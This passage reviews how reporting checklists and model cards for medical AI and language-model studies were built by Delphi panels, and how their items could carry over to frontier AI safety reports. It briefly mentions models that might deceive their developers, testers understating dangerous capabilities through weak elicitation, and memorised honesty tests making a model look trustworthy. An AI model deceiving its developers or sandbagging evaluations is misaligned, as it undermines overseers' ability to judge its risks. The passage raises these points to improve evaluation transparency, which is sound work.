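The Coalition for Health AI, a US organisation that also publishes a model card, used a different rule for its *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), which is for hospitals and developers of medical AI. The Coalition describes the procedure in a footnote and calls it a modified Delphi process. Groups of experts first drafted considerations on subjects such as safety, fairness and privacy. The Coalition then surveyed its wider community on these and discussed the results at a meeting in the autumn.

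A consideration entered the checklist if at least 50% of respondents rated it "Extremely Important", or if participants judged it extremely important after a second round of discussion. Considerations that met neither condition, but that at least 65% of respondents rated "Extremely Important" or "Very important", went into a separate reference table.

Suppose 100 people answered the survey. An item that 45 rated extremely important and 50 rated very important would have 95% support but would not qualify on its survey score. An item that 50 rated extremely important and 50 considered worthless would qualify. The rule favours items with enthusiastic supporters and, unlike the earlier example, sets no limit on low ratings. Only ratings in the top category count towards the 50% threshold, so it is not simply weaker than DECIDE-AI's 80%.

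It is harder to judge how much agreement the list reflects. The footnote does not give the number of respondents, and inclusion through discussion has no stated threshold. The footnote also does not mention a second anonymous rating, whereas Schifano and Niederberger treat at least two opportunities to respond, with feedback in between, as a defining feature of Delphi.

The checklist also includes items that call for a practice as well as a disclosure, so people who vote for them are endorsing both. One item, for example, asks whether a team will compare patients' outcomes across social groups, and a reviewer marks whether the team has met the criterion. The Coalition's survey measured importance, and a panel can rate an item as extremely important without knowing whether it is feasible. The Coalition writes that it does not expect all of its best-practice standards to be feasible yet, and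 that it wants to learn from organisations that try out the checklist.

### Experiments on the accuracy of Delphi groups

Most experiments on Delphi have tested whether it helps groups estimate facts or make forecasts. Rowe and Wright compared the results in two ways.

The first comparison was between Delphi and the average of separate individual answers, which is what an organiser would have after a single round. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. But only five of the 12 reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. The other seven offered qualified support, for example because Delphi did better more often than not but by a margin that could have been chance.

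Rowe and Wright also compared Delphi with ordinary group discussion. Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, the methods tied in two, and in another the better method depended on the task. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. One of these is the nominal group technique, in which people discuss their answers face to face but make their final judgements alone.

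Many of the participants were students who answered almanac questions, such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. If nobody in a group knows the answer, the group can learn little from the average of its guesses. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. Organisers also tend to simplify the method in the laboratory, and *Delphi* (1991) points to important differences from the original concept. Real panels of experts may therefore do better than the experiments suggest.

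The results support using Delphi instead of an open meeting when a question has a right answer and the panel knows something about it. They give only indirect support for using it to write checklists, because a checklist has no right answer against which such experiments could measure a panel's error. Anonymity may still protect a junior evaluator from the influence of a famous professor.

### Sackman's critique and the problem of conformity

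The harshest assessment came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, hasty judgements on complex issues and no systematic way of deciding who was an expert. He wrote that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable. He described the agreement that Delphi produced as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until experiments had shown it to be sound.

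Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare Delphi with competing methods. Rowe and Wright's tallies answer part of his critique by showing that groups usually become more accurate on questions with known answers. His objection that nobody checks Delphi results against an independent standard still applies to reporting checklists, for which such a standard is hard to imagine.

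Later experiments also partly support his worry about suggestion. Schifano and Niederberger describe a study by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed over 75% agreement. Below that level, some participants seemed to move deliberately away from the majority. If this holds for other panels, feedback partly creates the agreement it reports, and items that start with strong support gain the most.

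The kind of feedback matters too. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave one set of participants the group's averages, another the reasons behind other people's answers, and a third no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least often, but tended to become more accurate when they did. The other participants made larger changes that did not tend to make them more accurate. This supports showing checklist panellists the comments as well as the percentages. Comments can explain why an item such as the number of attempts matters, whereas a panellist who sees only "65%" may raise a rating just because the item is popular.

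Other design choices have less certain effects. Brookes and colleagues found that patients and professionals agreed more when they saw each group's ratings separately, but MacLennan and colleagues could not confirm this in a randomised study. Meijering and Tobi found that people who saw their own earlier answer changed it less often, but detected no effect on the final consensus. Question order can also influence ratings, but only seven of the 287 studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported randomising it.

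### What a vote for an item can establish

If 79% of a panel agree that a report should state the number of attempts, this shows that most panellists consider the information important after reading one another's objections. This is useful evidence because many panellists read such reports themselves, and an evaluator who cannot interpret a score without the number of attempts has a real need for it. If several professions rate the item similarly over two rounds with the same wording, it is less likely to be the particular concern of one group.

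The vote does not show that the disclosure will help readers reach better conclusions, or that the checklist is complete. Researchers could test whether the disclosure helps by giving some readers a report that states the number of attempts and others the same report without it, then comparing how well each group judges the model's abilities.

A high rating is also weak evidence that an item is a priority. As in DECIDE-AI, a panel can rate nearly everything highly when it doesn't have to give anything up to add an item. If the organisers want a short list, they could ask panellists to choose ten items, or to say which item they would remove to make room for a new one.

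An item's failure to reach the threshold can be equally hard to interpret. Some panellists may reject it because they find it unimportant, others because they dislike a word in it, and others because it applies to only some studies. This happened in the development of ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document), a reporting guideline for consensus studies in health research.

### What ACCORD asks consensus studies to disclose

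Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) developed the guideline in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* through a Delphi process of their own. Of the 72 people who agreed to join the panel, 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third. For agreement on an item, 80% of panellists had to choose "Agree" or "Strongly agree" in at least two rounds. Requiring two rounds guards against agreement that disappears once people have read the feedback.

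An item asking researchers to describe the role of patients and the public received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. It would have passed immediately under a rule that needed only one successful vote, but it failed under the stricter rule. Some panellists commented that it was relevant only to certain topics, while others disagreed about terms such as "lay" and "partner". The steering committee, whose 11 members had not voted in the Delphi rounds, unanimously put the item back, arguing that many consensus projects cannot do without patients. The committee may have been right, but as Gattrell and colleagues reported, the item in the published checklist rests on its judgement rather than the panel's vote.

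The final checklist has 35 items, 21 of them about methods. Several apply directly to the weaknesses described above. A consensus study should disclose:

- **The people:** who directed the study, how they chose the panel and decided on its size, how they recruited its members, and what conflicts of interest the organisers and panellists had.
- **The questions:** where the items came from, what evidence the panellists received, how the questionnaire presented each item, and which answers were available.
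- **The rule:** the definition of consensus, the reason for choosing it, and whether items that had met it went into later rounds.
- **The feedback:** what panellists learned after each step, and who could connect their names with their answers.
- **The organisers' influence:** whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions, and any departure from the protocol, with the reason.
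- **The results:** the number of panellists and the response rate at each step, the final outcome, and every item that the organisers changed or removed, with the time and the reason.

The guideline's reporting items also include the funder's role, any incentives for taking part, and a discussion of the study's limitations. Its developers wrote the guideline for health research, but a group building a checklist for AI safety evaluations could report almost all of the same items.

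ACCORD does not set a minimum threshold or number of rounds. Organisers can accept items at 50% agreement and still comply fully if they state and justify that threshold. None of its items specifically covers how people who dropped out had voted. In the invented example, a compliant report would show that the panel shrank from 40 to 34 and that the item passed with 79%. To show whether the item passed because six people left, the organisers would have to publish those people's first-round ratings.

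## Delphi-built checklists for language-model studies in medicine

Several groups of medical researchers have used Delphi processes to write reporting guidelines for studies of language models. The two broadest are TRIPOD-LLM (January 2025) and REFINE (February 2026). Both are for researchers who publish in journals, usually about a model that someone else built.

### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD began in 2015 as a reporting guideline for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, and a later version, TRIPOD+AI, covered machine learning. Language models fit this format poorly because the same model can summarise a discharge letter, translate it and answer the patient's questions about it. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended the checklist to these uses.

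Two of the organisers drafted candidate items from the earlier TRIPOD checklists and related literature. A five-person steering group, including both drafters, and a 13-member expert panel then expanded the list to 64 items. Of the 56 people sent the survey, 26 completed it. Fourteen respondents came from North America, five from Europe and two from Asia, and 20 of the 26 worked mainly in AI or a related field. Respondents rated each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion".

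The survey had no second round. The steering group and expert panel met online on 22 and 24 April 2024, with the first session held a day before the survey closed. They flagged every item that fewer than half of the respondents had rated essential, then discussed each item until nobody had further objections. The 50% threshold prompted discussion but didn't determine the outcome. The article doesn't list which items the group cut or merged, but the team published transcripts of both sessions.

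Gallifant and colleagues call this an "expedited Delphi process". It does not meet Schifano and Niederberger's definition of a Delphi process, because respondents outside the team could not reconsider their ratings after seeing other people's. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may have limited the consensus and the breadth of input. They accepted these limits because the field was moving fast, and planned for an expert panel to review the checklist every three months.

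### One hospital, two sets of items

According to the article, TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. But the printed checklist has 49 entries and marks 28 of them as applying to every study. The other entries have codes for the research designs and tasks they apply to.

The four designs are building or heavily retraining a model, developing methods such as a new prompting technique, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model in clinical work. The tasks include sorting text into categories, answering questions at length, summarising, translating and predicting patient outcomes. Authors choose the designs and tasks that match their study, and an interactive website lists the relevant items.

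Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a commercial chatbot can draft replies to patients' messages. The company discloses little about how it trained the model. The hospital's researchers first run the chatbot on 300 old messages and have doctors grade the drafts. Under the checklist, the study's design is evaluation of an existing model, and its task is answering questions at length. Of the checklist's 49 printed entries, 42 apply. The other seven cover how the developers trained the model, how they tuned it to follow instructions, thresholds for sorting text, preparation of text for summaries, the study protocol, study registration and patient involvement.

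The hospital can answer many of the 42 items from its own records, including where the messages came from, how it wrote the prompts, who graded the drafts and how often the graders agreed. But it probably can't give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the model's training data. A note below the checklist lets authors cite the developer's documentation or state that the information is not available, so the hospital can comply fully even if its readers learn nothing about the training data. Researchers do use the checklist for closed models. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, includes a completed copy that shows where the paper covers each item.

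Now suppose the hospital lets nurses use the drafts in a clinic and publishes a separate paper about it. The design becomes evaluation in a healthcare setting, and 43 entries apply. The researchers must now report the protocol, the registration details and any involvement of patients in the study. Two entries that applied to the first paper, one on computing resources and one on prompt engineering and settings such as temperature, no longer apply. The entries on how the researchers designed their prompts still do, but on a literal reading the researchers could leave out the temperature, even though the model's answers are now reaching patients. If the hospital reported both phases in one paper, it would have to complete 45 entries, including those two.

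The checklist has a similar gap for chatbots that talk to patients directly. It lists "conversational agent" as a task, but the entry on measuring the quality of generated text only has codes for five other tasks. Both gaps look more like oversights than decisions. Survey respondents could not have caught them, because the organisers adopted the system of designs and tasks at the meeting and the steering group approved the final groupings.

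### REFINE

Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, followed a more conventional Delphi process. Their checklist covers language models and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that may work with images or other data. Before recruiting anyone, the three-member steering committee published a protocol with the voting rules, the consensus thresholds and the conditions for closing each round. Of the 55 experts the committee invited, 54 took part, and all 54 completed both rounds.

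Panellists could vote to keep an item unchanged, keep it with changes or remove it, or answer "unsure". Keeping an item required 75% of the panel (41 of 54 people) to choose one of the two "keep" options. If at least a third of those voters wanted changes, the committee had to revise the item and put it to a second vote. Removing an item also required 75%, but any item without consensus after round two would be dropped.

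The panel approved all 39 draft items in round one. Three needed revision, and the committee split one of them in two, so four revised items went to a second vote along with nine new ones prompted by panellists' suggestions. All 13 passed, bringing the total to 49, which further merging and splitting reduced to 44. The panel's suggestions had a more visible effect than its votes, which largely confirmed the committee's draft. DECIDE-AI's panel had similarly rated nearly everything on its list highly.

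After the voting, the steering committee drafted detailed reporting instructions for each item, and three panellists reviewed them. Much of the checklist's work for authors comes from these instructions. For example, one item reads only "Output handling", but its instructions require authors to state the format of the model's answers, which of four levels of control they applied, and how they enforced it.

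The items fall into six sections: model specification, prompt design, control of randomness, dataset integrity, output evaluation and implementation. Authors answer "Yes", "Partial", "No" or "N/A" to each one. They decide for themselves which items don't apply, whereas TRIPOD-LLM uses codes for this. This avoids gaps like the one in the clinic example, but makes it easier to mark an inconvenient item "N/A".

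About 68% of the people who developed REFINE specialised in AI for radiology, and 51% were from Germany or the United States. Mese and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may miss the needs of other specialties, but argue that the items on prompts, randomness and leaked test data concern basic properties of language models and apply well beyond imaging. They did not have outside users try the checklist before release.

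### How a yes-or-no vote shortened a list

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies that use language models to label text, stand in for human participants or talk to real participants.

A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In round one, 68 of the 105 people invited rated these from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team kept every item with a positive average, dropping only the one on environmental impact. It merged six others into related items, leaving 22. In round two, 80 people, including 12 newcomers, had to vote "include" or "exclude" on every item. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 54) to pass, and 14 of the 22 did.

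All 80 panellists voted to include the exact model version, and 79 voted to include the exact prompts. The item on sharing conversation transcripts failed by one vote, with 53 in favour. An item on whether the model might have seen the test material during training got 45 votes, although the article warns that such exposure threatens a study's validity. In round one, about two-thirds of those with an opinion had favoured it. Several panellists told the organisers informally that they had voted against items because they applied to only some studies, not because they were unimportant. The team kept the eight failed items as optional entries in the online version.

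REFINE's panel had dropped no items from a longer list. The voting format probably explains part of the difference between the two panels, but they also came from different fields and started from different drafts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the format mattered.

The GUIDE-LLM organisers also departed from the usual Delphi process by not showing panellists the round-one results before round two. This removed an opportunity to learn from the group, but it also makes the high scores less likely to come from people following the majority. The ten core members may be an exception, because they had reviewed the first-round scores and could vote again.

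The radiology checklist is narrower. *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*, by Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues, began with a systematic review of 57 studies from May 2023 to March 2024. Twenty experts then used a Delphi process to choose the checklist's items. The resulting checklist, FLAIR, has 32 items in six categories, one of which is for further or optional aspects. It came out in February 2026, almost two years after the newest study reviewed, so the review could not cover reporting problems that arose with later models.

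These checklists overlap a good deal, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. Seven of FLAIR's 28 authors also worked on REFINE. So did Park (2025), who updated MI-CLEAR-LLM, a list of minimum reporting items for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. The organisers of REFINE and GUIDE-LLM both consulted TRIPOD-LLM when drafting their items. GUIDE-LLM's unanimous vote on the model version is stronger evidence than this overlap, because it came from a large panel in another field.

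### What authors have to disclose

| Subject | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version and last date of training | Name, developer, version, release date, training cutoff and means of access | Name, provider, size, exact version and means of access |
| Date of use | Date of the test, for closed models | Date of access, if the release date is unknown | Date of access |
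| Prompts | How authors designed and selected them, and with what data | Full text, version history and effects of different prompts | Exact text, including any system-wide instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and similar settings, where relevant | The same, plus how authors chose the final answer and how much repeated answers varied | Temperature, seed and number of runs, where applicable |
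| Test leakage | Dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data | Release date and earlier uses of the test data, and its separation from training data | Optional |
| Human graders | Qualifications, instructions, demographics and agreement | Number, role, experience, training and agreement | Whether and how people checked the outputs |
| Safety | Intended use and degree of human oversight | Safety tests, monitoring, foreseeable misuse and situations where nobody should use the model | Ethical implications, optional |

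The date of use matters because a company can change a closed model without changing its name. If the hospital ran its test in March and the company updated the chatbot in April, readers couldn't tell from the release date which version produced the drafts. TRIPOD-LLM handles this better than REFINE, which requires the date of access only when researchers can't find a release date.

REFINE is stricter about prompts than TRIPOD-LLM. It calls for the full prompt text and the number of attempts, while TRIPOD-LLM lets authors explain how they developed a prompt without printing it. Many published studies meet neither standard. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found none that reported its prompts in full and only one that referred to TRIPOD-LLM.

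Reporting the settings doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the answers. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the hardware performs the calculations, and that some newer models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. REFINE's item on repeated answers may stay useful longer than its item on settings, because a researcher can run the same prompt 20 times and report how much the answers differ without controlling any setting.

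Both medical checklists rely mainly on dates to address leakage. If the hospital also tests the chatbot on exam questions that went online in 2022, and the model's training data runs to 2025, readers can tell from the dates that the model may have learned the answers, but not whether it did. Neither checklist requires authors to test for memorised questions, and Feuerriegel and colleagues caution that such tests are often imperfect.

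The two medical checklists differ most on safety. TRIPOD-LLM has no item for safety tests, while REFINE has one on harmful, clinically unsafe or inaccurate answers, as well as items on privacy and oversight. REFINE's items address sensible concerns for a hospital, but they don't cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would try to deceive its developers.

### Using these items in frontier safety reports

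Most items on test methods, such as the model version, prompts and agreement between graders, would need little change for a safety report. For example, NAAIMES warns against using the test data to improve prompts, and REFINE has authors confirm that they did not do this. REFINE also has an item on comparing the model with expert clinicians, whose results would serve as a baseline in a safety evaluation.

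Parts of GUIDE-LLM are also useful for safety testing. When a model works through a long task using tools, printing every prompt may be impractical, so GUIDE-LLM recommends sharing the code, the configuration files or a description of how the system works. Its item on competing interests includes free access to models and computing power. This item would suit outside safety testers, who often depend on a developer for both.

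TRIPOD-LLM's modular format suits safety evaluations because they vary so much. A safety checklist could have one set of items for question-and-answer tests, another for tests in which a model works on a computer, and another for experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The panel would need to rate each item and its fit with each kind of test.

Other parts of the medical checklists transfer less well, partly because readers of the hospital study mainly worry that the chatbot's score is too high, while the main worry in a dangerous-capability evaluation is often that the score is too low because testers used weak elicitation or left safeguards on. TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE require studies to describe their prompts, but not to give a reason to believe that better prompts would not have raised the score. Neither checklist requires studies to report how many questions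 the model refused.

The consequences of leakage also depend on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of weapons knowledge may look more dangerous than it is, which is usually a safer mistake than making a model look more trustworthy than it is, as can happen when it has memorised a test of honesty.

A developer writing a frontier safety report also knows far more about the model than the hospital does. When the hospital writes that details of the training data are "not available", it doesn't know them, whereas a developer that gave the same answer would usually be withholding them. A checklist for developers therefore needs a separate answer for information they have chosen not to publish, with the reason. REFINE already requires a reason from authors who don't share their code, data or model weights. Some secrecy would be justified, since publishing the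 full prompts and questions from a weapons test could help someone do harm.

Feuerriegel and colleagues distinguish their checklist, which documents how researchers used a model in one study, from a model card, which documents the model itself. A frontier safety report has to document both. It usually comes out on the day of release, and the most thorough tests may have used an earlier snapshot of the model. The medical checklists have no item for differences between the model tested and the model released. Hospitals don't need one because they test products that are already on sale.

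Medical journals can also make authors follow these checklists. Gallifant and colleagues urge editors to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during submission and peer review, and Mese and colleagues want journals to add REFINE to their instructions for authors. An editor can refuse to publish the hospital's paper until it includes the prompts, whereas a company that publishes its own safety report has no such editor. REFINE has no item on funding or conflicts of interest, perhaps because medical journals already require authors to declare them. A checklist for company reports would have to include such items, such as who paid the outside testers and whether the company could change their findings before publication.

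## What a model card should contain, and who decided it

Mitchell and colleagues chose the nine sections of the original model card themselves, whereas the medical checklists came from panels. They presented the template at a conference in January 2019.

### The nine sections of the 2019 template

| Section | What the developer provides | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address | Spotting conflicts of interest and matching known bugs to the right version |
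| Intended use | Intended tasks and users, and uses to avoid | Deciding whether the model suits a purpose |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect accuracy | Seeing where the model might do worse, and which of these cases the developer tested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off scores and uncertainty | Seeing which kinds of error the developer tried hardest to avoid |
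| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and how the developer prepared them | Judging whether the test resembles real use |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data | Anticipating biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Scores for each factor and for combinations of factors | Finding failures that an average would hide |
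| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and their likely victims, and precautions | Seeing which harms the developer considered |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use | Knowing what remains uncertain |

In the sample card for the smile detector, the model was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this. Under "Factors", the card lists skin type as something that could affect accuracy, but only age and gender as characteristics tested. The developers did not test skin type because the test dataset had no labels for it, and the caveats mention this gap again. The template requires developers to explain any difference between the factors they list and those they test, which is one of its most useful features because they have to name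 what they did not test.

The other sample card, for the toxic-comment detector, compares two versions of the model. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Mitchell and colleagues use the contrast to argue that every new release needs an updated card.

Developers can still leave a lot out. Mitchell and colleagues write that the section on model details should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accept minimal information about training data. In their own card for the toxic-comment detector, they describe the training data as proprietary.

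### Why the template spread, and what it lacks

This leniency probably helped the template spread. A company could publish a card without revealing secrets or waiting for competitors to agree on the contents, and it could drop sections that did not fit. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that larger corporations in particular use such cards. Cards also became easy to write. *What's documented in AI?* lists an online form for cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with guidebooks, school lessons and a collection of Google's examples. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads, which gave developers a reason to write them.

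Publishing a voluntary template required no consensus process, so two documents called "model card" may have little in common. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not, and wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. They also recommended other checks, such as third-party audits and "adversarial testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

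The template also lacks fields that are essential for safety tests. A developer could complete all nine sections without disclosing the elicitation, the baseline or whether the safeguards were on. The section on intended use helps little, because a developer can write "not for weapons research" without disclosing whether the model could assist with it. Breaking down scores by group doesn't help much either, because it shows which people the model works worst for, not the most that a determined user could get out of it.

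### The Applied Model Card

A work group at the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which also produced the Assurance Reporting Checklist, wrote a model card for medical AI products. The draft released for public comment (CHAI, 2024) names 19 contributors. Eight worked for companies that sell software or AI services, including Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Aidoc, whose software analyses medical scans. They outnumbered the five from health systems such as the Mayo Clinic, even though health systems are the companies' customers and the card's main readers. Two more contributors came from research centres and four from CHAI itself. Nobody on the list represented a patients' organisation or a regulator.

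Aidoc completed the first card for a program that flags possible brain haemorrhages on CT scans, and CHAI presented it at a meeting in October 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* (2024) reports that Aidoc filled in the card in three to four hours, using documents it had already submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A company without such documents would probably need longer. Attendees agreed that a card should state whether patients had helped create and test the product. CHAI then gave its members the draft and invited the public to try it and comment between 22 November 2024 and 22 January 2025.

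*Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025) describes how CHAI reaches decisions, based on its work on an earlier guide. Work groups write the drafts, members answer surveys, and independent reviewers and the public give feedback. If there is no unanimous agreement, the chairs make the final recommendations. All nine authors had volunteered for CHAI, and one was its chief executive. CHAI's draft for the model card lists contributors and comment dates but no votes on individual fields. Judging by that record, the process was closer to consultation than to Delphi.

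The card's layout imitates a food label. The top gives the developer, a contact address, the version, the release date and any regulatory approval. "Uses and Directions" covers the intended uses and patients, how the product fits into clinical work, and settings to avoid. "Warnings" has fields for known risks and limitations, known biases and the level of clinical risk. "Trust Ingredients", the longest part, covers the software's output, the data behind it, measures against bias, monitoring, security and funding. "Resources", the last part, lists publications and trials and indicates whether the developer recommends asking patients for consent.

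"Key Metrics" has separate columns for usefulness, fairness and safety. In each column, the developer states what it wanted to measure, the result, how it interprets the result, the type of test, the test data and how it validated the result. Including an interpretation is better than giving only a score. Aidoc reported that its program detected 96.15% of haemorrhages and correctly left 94.83% of the other scans unflagged, against a goal of 80% for both. With 220 scans, that means the program missed four of the 104 haemorrhages and wrongly flagged six of the 116 other scans.

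Developers still decide which results belong under each heading. In the safety column, Aidoc reported that its program sent a notification in 34 seconds on average, compared with 268 seconds for an earlier device. Speed matters in an emergency, but Aidoc put the results showing how often the program misses a haemorrhage in the column on usefulness.

CHAI excludes general-purpose models from the card because it wants developers to describe a product for a particular medical use. If a product relies on such a model, the developer must name the model and its version. The card therefore can't replace a safety report on the model itself.

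The card has remained a draft for two years. In January 2025, CHAI planned to release an update within six months, according to Healthcare IT News. In November 2026, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still described the documents as the "current draft release". Meanwhile, CHAI has built an online form, a machine-readable version and a public registry of completed cards, which it announced in February 2025 with 36 supporting organisations. It has also had the card included in a technical guide from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data.

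### The US transparency rule and the FDA's example card

CHAI designed the card partly to help developers comply with HTI-1, a rule from the US government's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 "source attributes" of the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. In the instructions for its card, CHAI printed the rule's paragraph numbers beside the matching fields. Some fields, including those on clinical risk and patients' consent, go beyond the rule and have no such number.

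ONC has since repealed this part of the rule. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the source attributes and the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). In November, CHAI's website still promoted the card as a way to comply with HTI-1. Developers will lose that reason to complete the card once the repeal takes effect, although a hospital can still demand the same information in a contract.

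Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC might revisit some oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6, but it's unclear whether this would include new transparency requirements.

The FDA has taken a softer approach by making its model card voluntary. The card appears as an example in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance for makers of medical devices. The guidance would remain nonbinding even in its final form, and it was still a draft in May 2026, when *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) described it for device makers. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Healthcare IT News that the coalition's card was in "very strong alignment" with both the FDA's example and HTI-1.

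### The CLeAR principles and the field for known limitations

A shared template does not determine how much freedom developers should have in filling it in. The CLeAR Documentation Framework, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, offers principles for such choices and covers datasets, models and whole AI systems. Its 13 authors include Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the model card paper. They based the principles on their own experience in companies and research rather than a vote by a wider panel.

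CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Documentation is comparable if it follows a well-defined format that lets readers compare models, and legible if its intended readers can understand it. It is actionable if they can put it to practical use, and robust if it stays up to date. Chmielinski and colleagues also discuss the tradeoffs in documentation, and argue that it should be mandatory for anyone who creates, uses or sells AI systems.

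Making model cards easy to compare can leave less room for detail, for example in the field for known limitations. Suppose three companies sell software that detects brain haemorrhages, and each fills in that field by answering a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did you test the software on children?" A hospital could compare the three products in a minute. But if one company has found that its software misses a quarter of small haemorrhages when the patient moves during the scan, the list may have no place to report that.

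If the companies can write what they like, the card can include this finding, but the hospital will receive three cards that cover different subjects. It can't tell whether the other two products cope well with movement or whether their makers never checked. The company that tested most thoroughly may look worst because it has the most problems to report.

Free text doesn't guarantee detail either. In the field for known risks and limitations, Aidoc wrote mainly that the program's errors could waste radiologists' time. Under known biases it wrote "None", although it reported elsewhere on the card that the patients' race was unavailable, so the study could not have detected a difference in accuracy between racial groups. "None" could mean that a company looked for bias and found none, or that it could not look. CHAI notes that the example was still under review and is not an endorsement of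 the product.

A better field would combine a few fixed questions with space for an explanation. For each question, the developer could choose "tested, no problem found", "tested, problem found" or "not tested". Hospitals could compare the answers, and companies could still describe the haemorrhages their models miss. For a language model, the questions might cover other languages, long conversations and the use of tools. The card would be longer and take more effort to read, and developers would need to check every answer again when they update the model.

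### A short card or a long report

People also disagree about how long a model card should be. CHAI favours a short card because people with many different jobs help buy medical software. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) describes hospital committees having to work through highly technical documents and marketing presentations. In the same announcement, Elisabeth Garwood, a radiologist at UMass Memorial Health, argues that a digestible, standardised card makes products easier to compare and suits readers "from radiologists to legal teams".

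CHAI had also seen the drawbacks of longer documents. Elmore and colleagues report that developers and health systems found its full guide and checklists too complex to adopt easily. The FDA's draft guidance, as quoted by Healthcare IT News, states that research has shown model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. The added trust is useful only if the product deserves it.

The repeal of the US rule raised the question of whether anyone reads even a short card. ONC justified the repeal partly by citing developers' reports that most clinicians did not use the information. This is plausible, but the developers also bore the cost of providing it. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed the change, and that some identified the real readers as the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The American Hospital Association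 asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). A hospital committee can use a description of the training data to reject a product or demand another test, though a doctor on shift can do little with it.

Such a committee may need more information than a short card can hold. It would need to know how Aidoc chose the 220 scans to judge whether the results would apply in the committee's own hospital. The completed card takes up about five pages, yet it links to a separate document on the FDA's website for its methods. Anderson acknowledged that a user-friendly card might leave out whether the training data included people like the patient being treated. He also said that disclosing everything could expose a company's intellectual property.

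The case for a long document is stronger for frontier safety reports. If a developer concludes that its model could not give much help to someone building a biological weapon, outsiders need the details of many tests to check that conclusion, and those details don't fit on a one-page card.

Few people will read a 300-page report on the day a model comes out, and comparing reports is slow when companies arrange them differently. Most readers will rely on the summary, which the company also writes. The company could put a reassuring score on the first page and disclose only on page 212 that testers used an earlier snapshot of the model.

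Developers could reduce this problem by putting a short card with fixed fields at the front of the long report. For each dangerous-capability evaluation, the card would give the model snapshot tested, whether the safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the score with its margin of error, a baseline and the most important limitation. Each entry would link to the page with the full method. A reporting guideline would have to specify which items belong on the card, because otherwise a developer could report every item somewhere in the 300 pages and still publish a misleading summary.

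## STREAM, a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests

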